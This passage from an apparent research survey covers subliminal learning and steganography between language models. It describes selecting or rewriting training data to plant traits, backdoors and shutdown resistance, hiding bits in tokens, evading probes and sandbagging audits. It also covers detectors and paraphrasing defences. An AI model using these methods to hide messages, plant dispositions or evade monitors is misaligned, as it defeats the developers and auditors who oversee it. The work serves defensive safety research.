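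A commenter on the post proposed calling this "subtle generalisation" and keeping "subliminal learning" for transfer that does not cross models. Another objected that the two might work the same way, since in both, each example nudges the student slightly towards the trait and the nudges add up over thousands of examples. A third pointed out that the nudges rely on different kinds of association. Tweed is associated with Britain in the real world, so a mention of it can nudge any model trained on enough text about Britain, whereas a link between owls and some run of digits may exist only in one model's weights.

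Later evidence supports the distinction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) searched the Catholic data from a follow-up project for words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment". About one answer in 200 contained such a word. They then had the same teacher write new data and filtered it with a stronger model. In one run, students trained on the new data named Catholicism about half as often as students trained on the original data. The cues that the weaker filter missed seem to have caused much of the transfer.

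The same researchers found that lists of numbers can also carry a trait between model families, though only weakly. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on a million lists of numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Transfer between models is therefore a matter of degree, and weak transfer to an unrelated student doesn't prove that the data contain readable hints.

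### Choosing the outputs that leak most

Someone who knows about trait leakage could use it deliberately. In an attack Hollinsworth describes, the attacker gives a model a hidden malicious goal, has it write fine-tuning data that other people would find useful, and publishes the data. Anyone who trains the same base model on the data might then give their own model the goal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) carried out a related attack with ordinary prose.

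Avidan Shah and colleagues, in *Covert Influence Between Language Models* (2026), simulate a sender that goes further and chooses which of its outputs to pass on. They use "covert influence" as a general term for cases in which a student acquires a bias from data that show a reader little or no trace of it. Their sender ranks its outputs by an influence score, called MDCL, which measures how much more probable a text becomes when the model has a prompt describing the trait:

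MDCL(y) = (1/T) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | s, x, y₍<t₎) − log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

Here x is the request, y is a response of T tokens, and s is the trait prompt, such as "You love owls." Dividing by T keeps long responses from scoring highly just because they are long.

Suppose the request is for a good poem title, and the response is "A quiet night". For simplicity, treat each word as one token.

| Token | Probability without the owl prompt | Probability with it | Change in log-probability |
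|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.105 |
| quiet | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.405 |
| night | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.182 |

The changes add up to 0.482, so the score is about 0.16. The whole response is 1.62 times as probable with the owl prompt as without it, although nobody reading it would think of owls. A sender that wanted to spread a love of owls would keep this title and discard "A sunny morning", whose score is probably negative.

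Ordinary leakage also produces positive scores on average. If a teacher writes under the owl prompt, the average total change in log-probability is the relative entropy between its outputs with and without the prompt. Cachin applied this measure to the prisoners' letters, and it is never negative. Selection raises the average further by discarding the lowest-scoring texts, which leaves a statistical trace that an investigator might look for.

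Feng and colleagues report that, in supervised fine-tuning, students trained on high-scoring outputs acquired more of the trait than students trained on a random set of the same size. Shah's group also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and is updated using the teacher's probabilities. The study also covers prompting, in which the receiver reads the chosen outputs but its weights stay the same. That influence would start as soon as the receiver read the outputs, as with a steganographic message, and end with the conversation.

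### Hidden effects in data that other people wrote

A sender doesn't even need to write the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced logit-linear selection, which picks examples from a dataset that already exists. They worked with preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response and a rejected one. Developers use such pairs to make a model more likely to write the preferred kind of response. The method gives each pair the score

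w = [log p(r⁺ | x, s) − log p(r⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(r⁺ | x) − log p(r⁻ | x)]

where r⁺ is the preferred response and r⁻ the rejected one. The score is high if the trait prompt s widens the gap between them. If the log-probability of "A quiet night" rises by 0.48 and that of a rejected "A sunny morning" falls by 0.10, the pair scores 0.58. The sender keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains the student on them without the prompt.

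Students trained on such subsets preferred a chosen animal, took on a different persona, or replied in a language that appeared nowhere in the data. The same subset worked on models with different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeated the method with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and with misalignment. Every student tested showed more of the trait than it did before training or after training on a random subset. The experiments used only the first 20 tokens of each response.

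Lecture notes of the same title by Syla and Li (2026) explain why this might work. The theory assumes that the log-probability of a response is roughly the product of two lists of numbers, one for the system prompt and one for the exchange:

log p(r | x, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(x, r)

Each list has around 10,000 entries, far fewer than there are possible prompts and responses. Adding the owl prompt changes φ by a fixed amount v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ means no system prompt. The owl prompt therefore makes a response more probable whenever v · ψ(x, r) is positive. Fine-tuning is assumed to move the model's default φ towards the sum of the ψ vectors in the data. If most of those vectors have a small positive dot product with v, the model ends up behaving as if it had the owl prompt.

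A very slight bias in each example is enough to shift the model. Suppose each example pushes the model by 0.01 towards owls and by 1 in either direction at random. After 100,000 examples, the steady pushes total 1,000, while the random ones mostly cancel and typically leave about 316. An auditor who reads the examples one at a time sees almost only the random part.

The theory also assumes that different models have nearly the same ψ, which would explain why a subset chosen with one model works on another. That assumption seems to hold much better for prose than for numbers. In one test, Blank and colleagues gave Qwen and OLMo steering vectors for the same ten traits. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote under each trait, as if the trait affected numbers differently in the two models.

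Shah's group found a related difference between prose and numbers using persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Projecting a text onto such a vector measures how far processing the text moves the model's activations towards the trait. These projections predicted which prose would pass on a trait, but not which numbers would. Feng and colleagues report that numbers also passed the influence to other models less readily than prose did. It seems that the chosen prose resembles the trait in a way that affects a model's activations as it processes the text, while the numbers have their effect only through training. The persona vector may also be the wrong one to look for in numbers, and the same doubt applies to Hadley and Gultepe's search for an animal vector.

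Developers can also plant a side effect without a teacher that has the trait. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, combined logit-linear selection and phantom transfer with two search methods that repeatedly rewrote data and kept the best results. They produced 6,575 datasets that looked like ordinary training data but each caused one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Many also worked on other families of models. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect in 63 per cent of trials, where guessing would score 50 per cent, and a frontier model did so in 86 per cent. Logit-linear selection and phantom transfer, which came from work on subliminal learning, did better with simple preferences than with open-ended behaviours.

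### Whose intention counts?

Deliberate selection falls between steganography and accidental leakage. The payload is a disposition that the student absorbs in training without decoding anything, just as it would from a teacher that was not meant to pass it on. Syla and Li therefore warn against thinking of such effects as encryption. But the sender chose the data for their effect on the student, so the signal is as deliberate as the one in Alice's letters.

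Some of the pairs that Feng and colleagues selected came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The people who wrote those answers were trying to help, not to make a language model like owls. Feng and colleagues pursued that goal only through their choice of which answers to keep, so reading the answers more closely could never reveal it.

The way a dataset passes on a trait does not show whether anyone intended it to. Numbers that pass on a trait only to copies of the teacher model may come from a careless developer or a saboteur, and so may prose that passes one on to every model. Showing that a dataset works by subliminal learning therefore does not rule out that someone planted the trait on purpose.

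### A sender that cannot compute the score

The sender in Shah's simulation can do more than most models can in practice. It can write many outputs, measure the probability of each with and without a trait prompt, and discard most of them. A chatbot normally writes one answer and cannot look up its own probabilities. It also cannot judge the effect by reading. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones were linked to a trait.

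Anyone who can run an open model can do all this, because they can compute its probabilities. So can an AI agent with access to a copy of its own weights and permission to run code. A model that filters training data or labels preferences is a harder case. It chooses among other people's texts, and its dispositions might tilt those choices without any calculation, but it is not known how closely the choices would follow the influence score.

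Weak selection would achieve less. If scores followed a bell curve, keeping the top 5 per cent of outputs would raise the average score by about two standard deviations. Keeping the better of every two outputs would raise it by just over half a standard deviation, and choosing at random would not raise it.

But a sender still leaks its traits even when it gains nothing from selection. The students in the original owl experiment learned their preference from numbers that nobody had ranked. If the sender and receiver are copies of the same model, the sender could pass on a simple preference just by writing normally. According to *Beyond Owls* (2026), subliminal learning can also transfer more complex payloads, such as a skill or a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour only when some trigger appears. Feng and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment with a teacher that answered in French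 whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its students picked up the habit from number lists, though they trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which carry much more information than the numbers alone.

The sender cannot control how the developer trains the student. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student trained with LoRA at rank 1 named cats 87 per cent of the time, and the fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. Transfer also became stronger when they penalised large changes to the weights, which one might expect to protect a student. This may be because the penalty, like LoRA, makes individual lists harder to memorise.

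The sender may not control all of the data either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that subliminal learning almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. A single contributor to a large public dataset would therefore have trouble passing on a plain preference. But for traits that depend on a trigger, *Homeopathic Learning* reports that models trained only on the poisoned examples learned little or nothing, and that adding clean data to those examples made the trait appear more often when the trigger was present.

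## Which detectors find each one?

Text that carries a hidden message or a leaked trait can look harmless, so an investigator needs more than careful reading to find either one. Researchers have built several detectors, but most suit either steganography or trait leakage. A hidden message helps a receiver that reads it, whereas a leaked trait changes a student that trains on it, so a test for one effect can easily miss the other.

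### Why reading the text is not enough

Reading the output catches clumsy codes. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues found that models could not hide even short messages from a monitor under ordinary conditions, but could with extra help, such as an unmonitored scratchpad and a chance to agree on a code. Reading can't detect leakage through numbers, since even the model that wrote the numbers can't identify which ones carry its trait. Odd wording doesn't prove steganography either, because it can be a harmless leftover of training, as the "illusions" in o3's reasoning may be.

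A statistical test like the one Cachin's warden uses needs a sample of innocent text, and nobody has a trustworthy one for a model's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues describe two more problems that even a perfect sample would not solve. Some schemes produce text with exactly the same distribution as innocent text, so no comparison can reveal them. In others, the sender picks existing, unaltered texts whose natural features already encode the message. Logit-linear selection works in a similar way, but it passes on a disposition instead of a message.

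Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a public model to leak passwords from its prompts. An investigator can compare the altered model's output with the original's, but Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) argue in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* that this shows little, because all fine-tuning changes a model's output. They trained several models to hide one bit in each token. For most of them, the divergence from the original was within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning.

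They also calculate that a model could hide ten bits in a token while adding only about 0.04 bits of divergence. Hiding ten bits means sorting the vocabulary into 1,024 groups and choosing a token from the right one. The 0.04 figure depends on the right group containing one of the model's two most likely tokens. Most of the groups would contain only unlikely tokens, so the measurements at one bit per token are better evidence.

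### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues' method doesn't need innocent text because it measures how much a text helps its readers. People usually hide messages to achieve some further goal. Simmons's prisoners, for example, wanted to escape, and a message that helped them would eventually affect their actions. An auditor can therefore give the same text to the suspected receiver and to a sentinel, set both a task, and see which benefits more.

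The measure relies on a notion of usable information. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original in the usual mathematical sense, but it is useless to a reader without the key. Anwar and colleagues define the usable information in a text as the improvement it brings to a particular reader on a particular task:

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

Here U is the best score that the reader can expect, such as the proportion of questions it answers correctly. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

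Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

If the receiver benefits from the text and the gap is positive, the normalised gap is the share of the benefit that the sentinel could not obtain. It is zero if the text helps both equally and one if it helps only the receiver.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on a version of the coin task that Skaf's group had used. They trained three versions of a model to track a coin through a series of flips. One had no code, another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third used those words but could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

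Here the four-word model is the receiver and the two-word model is the sentinel. Reading the four-word model's reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 0.52, or 52 percentage points. This is about as much as the task allows, since guessing is right half the time. The same reasoning raised the sentinel's accuracy by 0.37. The gap is 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, and the normalised gap is 0.15 / 0.52, or about 0.29. The sentinel therefore gained about 29 per cent less than the receiver, presumably because it had only half of the code.

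The normalised gap rose to 0.92 when the sentinel was the model with no code, and was close to zero when it was a copy of the receiver. The two-word model's reasoning produced a gap of 0.70 against the model with no code. The sentinel lacked two codewords there, as in the example that gave 0.29, but this time it understood no others. Counting unknown codewords is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the sentinel can do.

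### Ciphers, secrets and loan summaries

In a simpler experiment, Anwar and colleagues created the hidden information themselves. They had a Qwen model write out its reasoning for problems such as school mathematics, then encrypted some of the words with Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The receiver always saw the plain text, and the sentinel saw the encrypted version. When the sentinel was the same Qwen model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from zero with no encryption to one with every word encrypted.

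This was a check on the test itself, because the researchers had built the difference in. When the sentinel was a much smaller model and few words were encrypted, the gap was negative. The small model did worse without the text, so it had more room to improve when given it. A weak sentinel can therefore make the test miss a real code as well as produce a false alarm.

The choice of task matters as much as the choice of sentinel. Rot13 leaves numerals unchanged, so in the first experiment the researchers had to write numbers as words to encrypt them. When they left the numerals alone, encryption hardly affected how well the sentinel predicted the answers. They then inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the reasoning and asked both readers whether a text contained one. This time, the gap between them rose sharply with encryption. The same text can therefore hide information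 relevant to one question but not to another, and an auditor who picks the wrong question will miss it. Anwar and colleagues recommend using a set of tasks based on specific threats.

A more realistic test used GPT-4.1 as both sender and receiver. The researchers fine-tuned it to solve programming problems while planting a backdoor activated by a secret input, and to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaced pairs of letters. The auditing task was to recover the secret input from the reasoning. The gap grew against every sentinel as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000.

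Oddly, the gap was smaller when the sentinel was based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family may share habits that help them read each other's ciphers, or GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have kept it from attempting to decode them. The gap may therefore depend partly on how closely the sentinel is related to the receiver, and a more distant sentinel may fail for reasons unrelated to the code.

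Letting the sentinel reason longer also reduced the gap. In the coin task, the researchers extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The longer it reasoned, the more often it worked out that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails. So when a sentinel has to answer immediately, a gap may show only that the code takes some reasoning to decode.

The loan experiment produced a code with no positive gap. A Qwen model summarised each loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the training data, the decision labelled correct was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones. A model that judged only by income and expenses would have been correct 70 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning rewarded negative summaries of English applicants and positive ones of Welsh applicants, and penalised any mention of nationality.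 The trained model decided about 90 per cent of cases correctly, so its summaries clearly conveyed something useful.

The original model, acting as the sentinel, could also use the summaries, and both it and the receiver predicted the decision with 88 per cent accuracy. The summaries raised the receiver's accuracy by 11 percentage points and the sentinel's by about twice as much, which gives a normalised gap of −1. Neither model could work out an applicant's nationality from the summary. The summary's tone conveyed approval or disapproval, which any capable model can detect.

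By this measure the summaries were not steganographic, although training had reinforced a code in them, as in Karpov's dog-whistling. But the same pressure can eventually lead to a private code. Anwar and colleagues based their task on a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model also used tone at first. After much more training, the model switched to a code that gave it an advantage over the untrained model. The gap can detect that change.

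### When the gap misleads

Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the gap. The auditor can intercept the text and show it to both readers. The auditor can also score the readers' responses safely, for example by running an agent's commands in an isolated test environment. The hidden content must also have an effect during the test. If a receiver reads an instruction today and acts on it next month, the gap may be zero.

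A model's written reasoning usually meets these conditions. Messages between agents can have more difficulty meeting them, since an agent may act on a message only after many other events. However, the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, not how much there is. A single bit indicating to an agent whether anyone is watching could produce a large gap, though it would barely change the statistics of a long text.

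A receiver that knows about the test might sandbag, or deliberately do badly. If it acts as if the text is no help, the gap disappears. Anwar and colleagues reply that sandbagging is harder here than in an ordinary test. A receiver that ignored the text altogether would look suspicious, so it has to do about as well as the sentinel. It may not know how well the sentinel does, especially if the auditor keeps the sentinel's identity secret or uses several sentinels.

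This reply is most convincing when the receiver can't easily separate what it learned openly from what it learned through the code. It is less convincing when the receiver can act as if it didn't have the code. If the text contains ordinary reasoning as well as a code, the receiver can use only the reasoning and look much like an honest reader. If the task is to extract a password, the receiver can simply fail, as a sentinel without the code would.

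Honest mistakes can have similar effects. The definition uses the best score each reader could achieve, but researchers estimate that score by prompting the models. A bad prompt for the sentinel makes the estimated gap too large, and a bad prompt for the receiver makes it too small.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a positive gap can't distinguish information that a sender hid on purpose from information that a less capable sentinel failed to understand. For example, a compressed but honest proof would help a strong mathematician more than a weak one. They suggest using several sentinels of different abilities. If the gap persists even with very capable sentinels, lack of ability is a less likely explanation. The gap could still come from private shorthand, which a model could develop because it is efficient and which no outsider could read.

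### Planting passwords to catch a tampered model

An investigator with access to a model's activations has another way to look for steganography. Westphal and colleagues studied models that an attacker had fine-tuned to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt. The attack turns the secret into 32 bits and divides the vocabulary into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. The model then writes 32 tokens of ordinary-looking text, taking each token from the group that matches the next bit.

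TrojanStego, an earlier version of this attack, grouped tokens by whether their number in the model's vocabulary list was odd or even. A standard classifier learned that rule perfectly. Westphal and colleagues replaced it with a random cut through the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Someone who knows the random seed can repeat the cut and decode the text, which is much harder to do without the seed. The altered models hid the whole secret correctly in 9 to 78 per cent of cases that resembled their training data, depending on the model and the scheme.

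To detect such a model, the researchers put 1,000 known secrets into prompts and recorded the model's activations as it wrote. They then trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict the secret from the activations. In an ordinary model, the secret should have little effect on the wording of a summary, so a probe should have trouble predicting it.

One set of probes predicted each of the 32 bits. At the final layer, they were right 95 to 100 per cent of the time for most of the altered models and about 60 per cent of the time for the originals. These probes require knowledge of the code. Their success at the final layer is unsurprising, because that layer determines the next token, which carries the bit.

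A second kind of probe is more useful to an investigator who doesn't know the code. It predicts the secret's embedding directly from the activations. This probe too recovered more from the altered models than from the originals, though the differences were smaller. Westphal and colleagues then scrambled the bits in a way that depended on the secret, so that nobody could decode the output. The probe still recovered more of the secret from the altered models, except in one that was fully fine-tuned. The bit probes detected the tampering in only three of eight cases.

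A model trained only on the attack would also be easy to spot because it gets worse at other tasks. Most such models lost between 9 and 20 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and common sense, and some lost more than 30. When ordinary instructions and answers made up a quarter of the training data, the losses were much smaller, but the leak remained. The bit probes still worked, with at least 96 per cent accuracy in 15 of 16 cases.

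An attacker who knows about the probes can train against them. *Now You (Still) See Me* describes models that evaded both the simple probes and more flexible ones not used in training, while still leaking the exact secret in 58 to 79 per cent of cases. A targeted change to the data made the models detectable again.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt from its data

Trait leakage needs a different approach, because the dataset contains no message to decode and the trait may not show until a student model has trained on the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a system prompt that would explain the data.

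The idea is that a teacher's prompt predicts the teacher's output better than any other prompt does. Suppose the teacher wrote each answer y to a request x under the prompt s*. For another prompt s, the expected loss is the average of −log p(y | x, s), which measures how badly the model predicts the answers under s. It splits into two parts:

L(s) = average over x of [H(p(· | x, s*)) + D(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))]

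The first part, H, is the entropy of the teacher's answers, meaning their inherent unpredictability, and is the same whichever prompt the investigator tries. The second part is the relative entropy that Cachin used. It is at its minimum of zero when s is the teacher's own prompt, so no other prompt can achieve a lower expected loss. Under mild conditions, every other prompt has a higher expected loss.

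For example, suppose a teacher chooses between the numbers 3 and 7, and its owl prompt raises the probability of 7 from 0.5 to 0.6. Predicting its choices with the correct probability of 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.673, using natural logarithms. Without the owl prompt, the loss is 0.693. A prompt that raised the probability to 0.7 would give an even higher loss of 0.696. These differences are tiny for one number but add up over thousands.

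Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE approximates the best one in two stages. It begins with a soft prompt, which is 128 lists of numbers that take the place of the words in a system prompt. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model predicts the dataset as well as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The soft prompt works, but a person can't read it.

The researchers then ask the model to repeat its system prompt. Models can often put a soft prompt into words, but they sometimes give a generic answer. SALVE therefore builds the answer one sentence at a time. In each of up to 12 rounds, it generates 64 possible continuations, measures how well each resulting prompt predicts 256 examples from the dataset, and keeps the best four.

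Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5 teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, making five attempts for each animal. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 attempts. One prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". LARGO, the method SALVE builds on, succeeded in seven of the 20 attempts, and seven other methods never named the animal.

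The true prompts had an average loss of 0.410 on the number lists, compared with 0.523 for no prompt. SALVE's prompts reached 0.437, about three-quarters of the way from no prompt to the true one. Some other methods came close to that loss with gibberish, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a readable explanation.

### Traits that the student did not learn

SALVE also recovered the teacher's favourite animal from data that had little or no effect on a student. For example, two Llama students barely changed after training on number lists, yet SALVE identified the animal from the same lists. The lists contained the information, but ordinary fine-tuning had not made the students express it.

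The Llama students began to pick up the preferences when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing. Training only the embeddings had the same effect. This fits Nief's finding that the effect depends on the prompt a student sees in training. It is also another reason a developer can't clear a dataset by training one student on it and finding no change.

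The researchers also diluted the animal data with unrelated numbers. SALVE stopped identifying the animal at roughly the same dilution at which the students stopped acquiring the trait. For datasets like these, a failed search is some evidence that students won't acquire a trait, though a trait that appears only after a trigger could behave differently.

SALVE is much less reliable when the teacher had no prompt to recover. When Hu and colleagues used a steering vector to give teachers a preference for an animal, SALVE identified the animal in 22 of 108 attempts. In about a third of all attempts, the search's candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but the search selected another one. A more generic prompt sometimes predicted the numbers better, perhaps because no short text has quite the same effect as a vector.

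SALVE can also find traits in preference data chosen by logit-linear selection. Hu and colleagues used it on pairs selected to promote sycophancy or misalignment. From each recovered prompt, a second model generated five guesses about how training might have changed the student, and a third model judged whether any guess was right. The success rate averaged 65 per cent for sycophancy and 75 per cent for misalignment, and was nearly always zero for randomly chosen pairs.

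One of the exceptions shows why such controls matter. For one random set, SALVE returned an empty prompt, and the second model still guessed sycophancy in four of ten trials. Sycophancy is an easy guess because it is a common fault in language models, so a correct guess from a vague prompt is weak evidence. A prompt that names an unusual animal is much stronger evidence.

Even a clear result doesn't show that anyone wrote the recovered prompt, because the prompt could also describe a teacher that picked up its preference by accident.

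### Looking inside the student

An investigator can also examine how a dataset would change a model before training the model on it. Hadley and Gultepe gave an unaltered model number lists from a steered teacher and calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations. This gradient shows how a small change to the activations would affect the model's predictions of the numbers. If a shift towards cats would improve those predictions, the average gradient should align with the steering vector for cats.

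In Gemma, the gradients for each dataset matched its teacher's vector more closely than they matched the vectors for other animals. Steering with the average gradient also moderately shifted Gemma's stated preferences. The match was weaker in Llama, where steering with the gradient had no coherent effect. In both models, the gradients were uninformative for data from prompted teachers.

The method also relied on knowing which vectors to look for. When Hadley and Gultepe translated the gradients directly into tokens, the gradients were too weak to produce animal words. They concede that they would probably not have identified the trait without the correct vectors. A developer worried about a particular trait, such as a tendency to flatter, could prepare a vector for it, but that would not help detect an unexpected one.

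Examining the activations alone was even less informative. The researchers compared the model's average activations on steered and ordinary numbers and found no difference they could connect to the animals.

The trait may be easier to find after training. Julian Minder and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations before and after subliminal training. According to Hadley and Gultepe, the difference could reveal the implanted behaviour. The researchers could translate this difference into the tokens it makes more likely, or add it to the activations and watch what the model does.

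Hadley and Gultepe translated the activation difference in their own students into tokens. These included words such as "Cats" and "Eagles" when the teacher had been steered, but most had nothing to do with the animal when the teacher had been prompted. How well activation comparison works may therefore depend on how the teacher acquired its trait. It also can't be used as early as SALVE or a gradient audit, because it requires a trained student, though not necessarily a released one.

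### Why each detector tends to miss the other signal

| Detector | What the investigator needs | On hidden messages | On a leaked preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic gap | The text, the suspected receiver, a sentinel and a task with known answers | Positive if the messages help the receiver more | Usually near zero, since reading the data has little effect |
| Secret-predicting probes | The model's activations and secrets to plant in its prompts | Can expose a model trained to leak the secrets | No varying secret to predict |
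| SALVE | The dataset and the weights of a suitable model | At most, what the messages have in common | Often names it, especially if the teacher had a prompt |
| Gradient audit | The dataset, the model's weights and candidate vectors | Differences between messages tend to average out | Has worked on data from steered teachers |
| Activation comparison | The model before and after training | May show that training changed the model, but not what a message says | Can reveal it after training |

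Suppose an auditor applies the steganographic gap to numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher. The receiver is a copy of the teacher's original model, the sentinel is an unrelated model, and the task is to name the teacher's favourite animal. Reading the numbers helps neither model do this, so the gap is zero, and the normalised gap is undefined because its denominator is also zero. The trait would appear only after training on the numbers, but the method requires the effect to occur during the test.

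The auditor could instead train both models on the numbers before asking about animals. The gap would then probably be positive, but only because the copy shares the teacher's starting weights. The adapted test would detect leakage but no longer distinguish it from steganography.

Probes that predict a planted secret have a similar limitation. They work because the secret varies between prompts and the tampered model's activations vary with it. A teacher model that prefers owls has the same preference whatever numbers it writes, so the probe has no variation to predict.

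SALVE has the opposite limitation, because it looks for one prompt that fits the whole dataset. Suppose a sender writes "all" for 0 and "the" for 1, and its messages contain equal numbers of each. A single prompt could explain the equal frequencies, but it couldn't predict which word comes next. If the scheme were perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, an innocent prompt would best explain the stegotexts, however much data the investigator had.

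SALVE can sometimes find what training examples have in common even when they are encoded. Hu and colleagues applied it to an attack on services that let customers fine-tune a company's model. The attacker teaches the model a cipher with harmless examples, then trains it on harmful requests and answers written in that cipher. One of the four ciphers was steganographic and hid each word of the message at the end of a line of poetry.

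The researchers ran SALVE on the second part of the data, using models that had already learned the cipher. For every cipher and both models, at least one of four attempts produced a prompt that contained harmful instructions or referred to harmful topics. One included the instruction to "do evil, evil things". With models that had not learned the cipher, the results were generic in all but one case.

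This worked because every example taught the model to comply with harmful requests. The company would learn that the poems were training its model to do harm, but it would have to decode a poem to find out what it said.

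## What does paraphrasing remove in each case?

Unlike the detectors described so far, paraphrasing changes the text. Another model rewrites it, trying to keep the meaning while replacing the wording. If Alice has hidden a bit in the choice between "all" and "the", the new sentence may contain neither word, and then Bob can't recover the bit. Similarly, JPEG compression in Chu's experiment preserved the maps' visible content but removed the hidden photographs.

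A developer can use paraphrasing as a defence or as a test. As a defence, the paraphraser rewrites each message or piece of reasoning before the receiver sees it, which can break a code even if nobody knows it is there. As a test, an investigator compares how well the receiver does with the original text and with the paraphrase. If it does worse with the paraphrase, something in the original wording may have helped it. The test is much harder than the defence because the investigator has to rule out every other reason for the result.

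### How many bits get through

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, proposed paraphrasing as a defence and measured how much it removed. They first showed that hidden reasoning could help a model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give political opinions that matched the user's. Users revealed their politics only indirectly, by giving their birth year and saying whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model first had to work out the election year.

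When the model answered immediately, it matched the user's views 54 per cent of the time. Another version began its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each of which stood for an election year, and matched the user's views 80 per cent of the time. A version that picked its opening sentence at random did no better than the one that answered immediately, so the improvement came from using the sentences as a code for the year.

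Roger and Greenblatt measured the defence using programs they wrote to hide messages. These programs could call language models as often as necessary, and they assumed a model working alone would do no better. An encoder answered a question while hiding a random string of bits, a paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. The paraphraser was GPT-3.5, while most of the encoders used the stronger GPT-4. A weaker paraphraser is safer because a stronger one that could read the code might also preserve it.

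They estimated the number of bits that got through each answer as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

where n is the length of the message in bits and f is the fraction of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly. For long messages this is a little less than n times f. A 30-bit message that came through intact in 8 per cent of answers would count as 2 bits per answer.

Some schemes hid several bits in an answer without noticeably making it worse. After paraphrasing, almost all the schemes conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, and only those that damaged answer quality the most conveyed more than one. Roger and Greenblatt put the overall limit after paraphrasing at 3 bits per kilobyte (roughly 170 words of English).

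If a paraphraser rewrites a long chain of thought piece by piece, each piece can contribute very little to a hidden calculation. A short signal could still survive, since three bits are enough to pick one of eight options.

The average can also hide occasional complete successes. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each spot a hidden message in 90 per cent of texts, independently of each other. The message gets through when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, which happens 9 per cent of the time. For a 30-bit message, that averages 2.7 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt therefore also penalised answers that looked suspicious, such as those with long invented acronyms. One scheme replaced any of its own answers that had suspicious features, and it still got about 2 bits through.

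Paraphrasing lowered the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on everyday requests by 8 per cent, as judged by another model, but made little difference on mathematics. At 2023 prices, it added about 5 per cent to the cost of using GPT-4 and about 50 per cent to the waiting time.

### Choices that a paraphraser cannot change

Some choices are hard to change without spoiling the text. The choice of example in an explanation can convey information, and a weak paraphraser may not think of another example as good. The order of two steps in a program can convey one bit, and a paraphraser that doesn't fully understand the program can't tell whether swapping them is safe. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices of this sort, for instance by expecting a model to use the standard example of a phenomenon.

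The packing task in Schulz's experiments has the same weakness, because the hidden values lay in which combinations of items the model tried. A faithful paraphrase would have to keep those combinations, so it would probably keep the code too.

Developers also have to decide when to paraphrase. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training could stop its language from drifting, because the model would do worse whenever a paraphrase failed to preserve its meaning. But training might also reinforce codes that survive paraphrasing, which would be a more robust form of selected encoding. The developer could instead train without a paraphraser and add one only at deployment. If performance holds up, that is some evidence that the model isn't relying on a code. If training without a paraphraser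 produces a code, the developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one, in the hope that codes adapted to the first would fail with the second.

### Teaching a model from paraphrased reasoning

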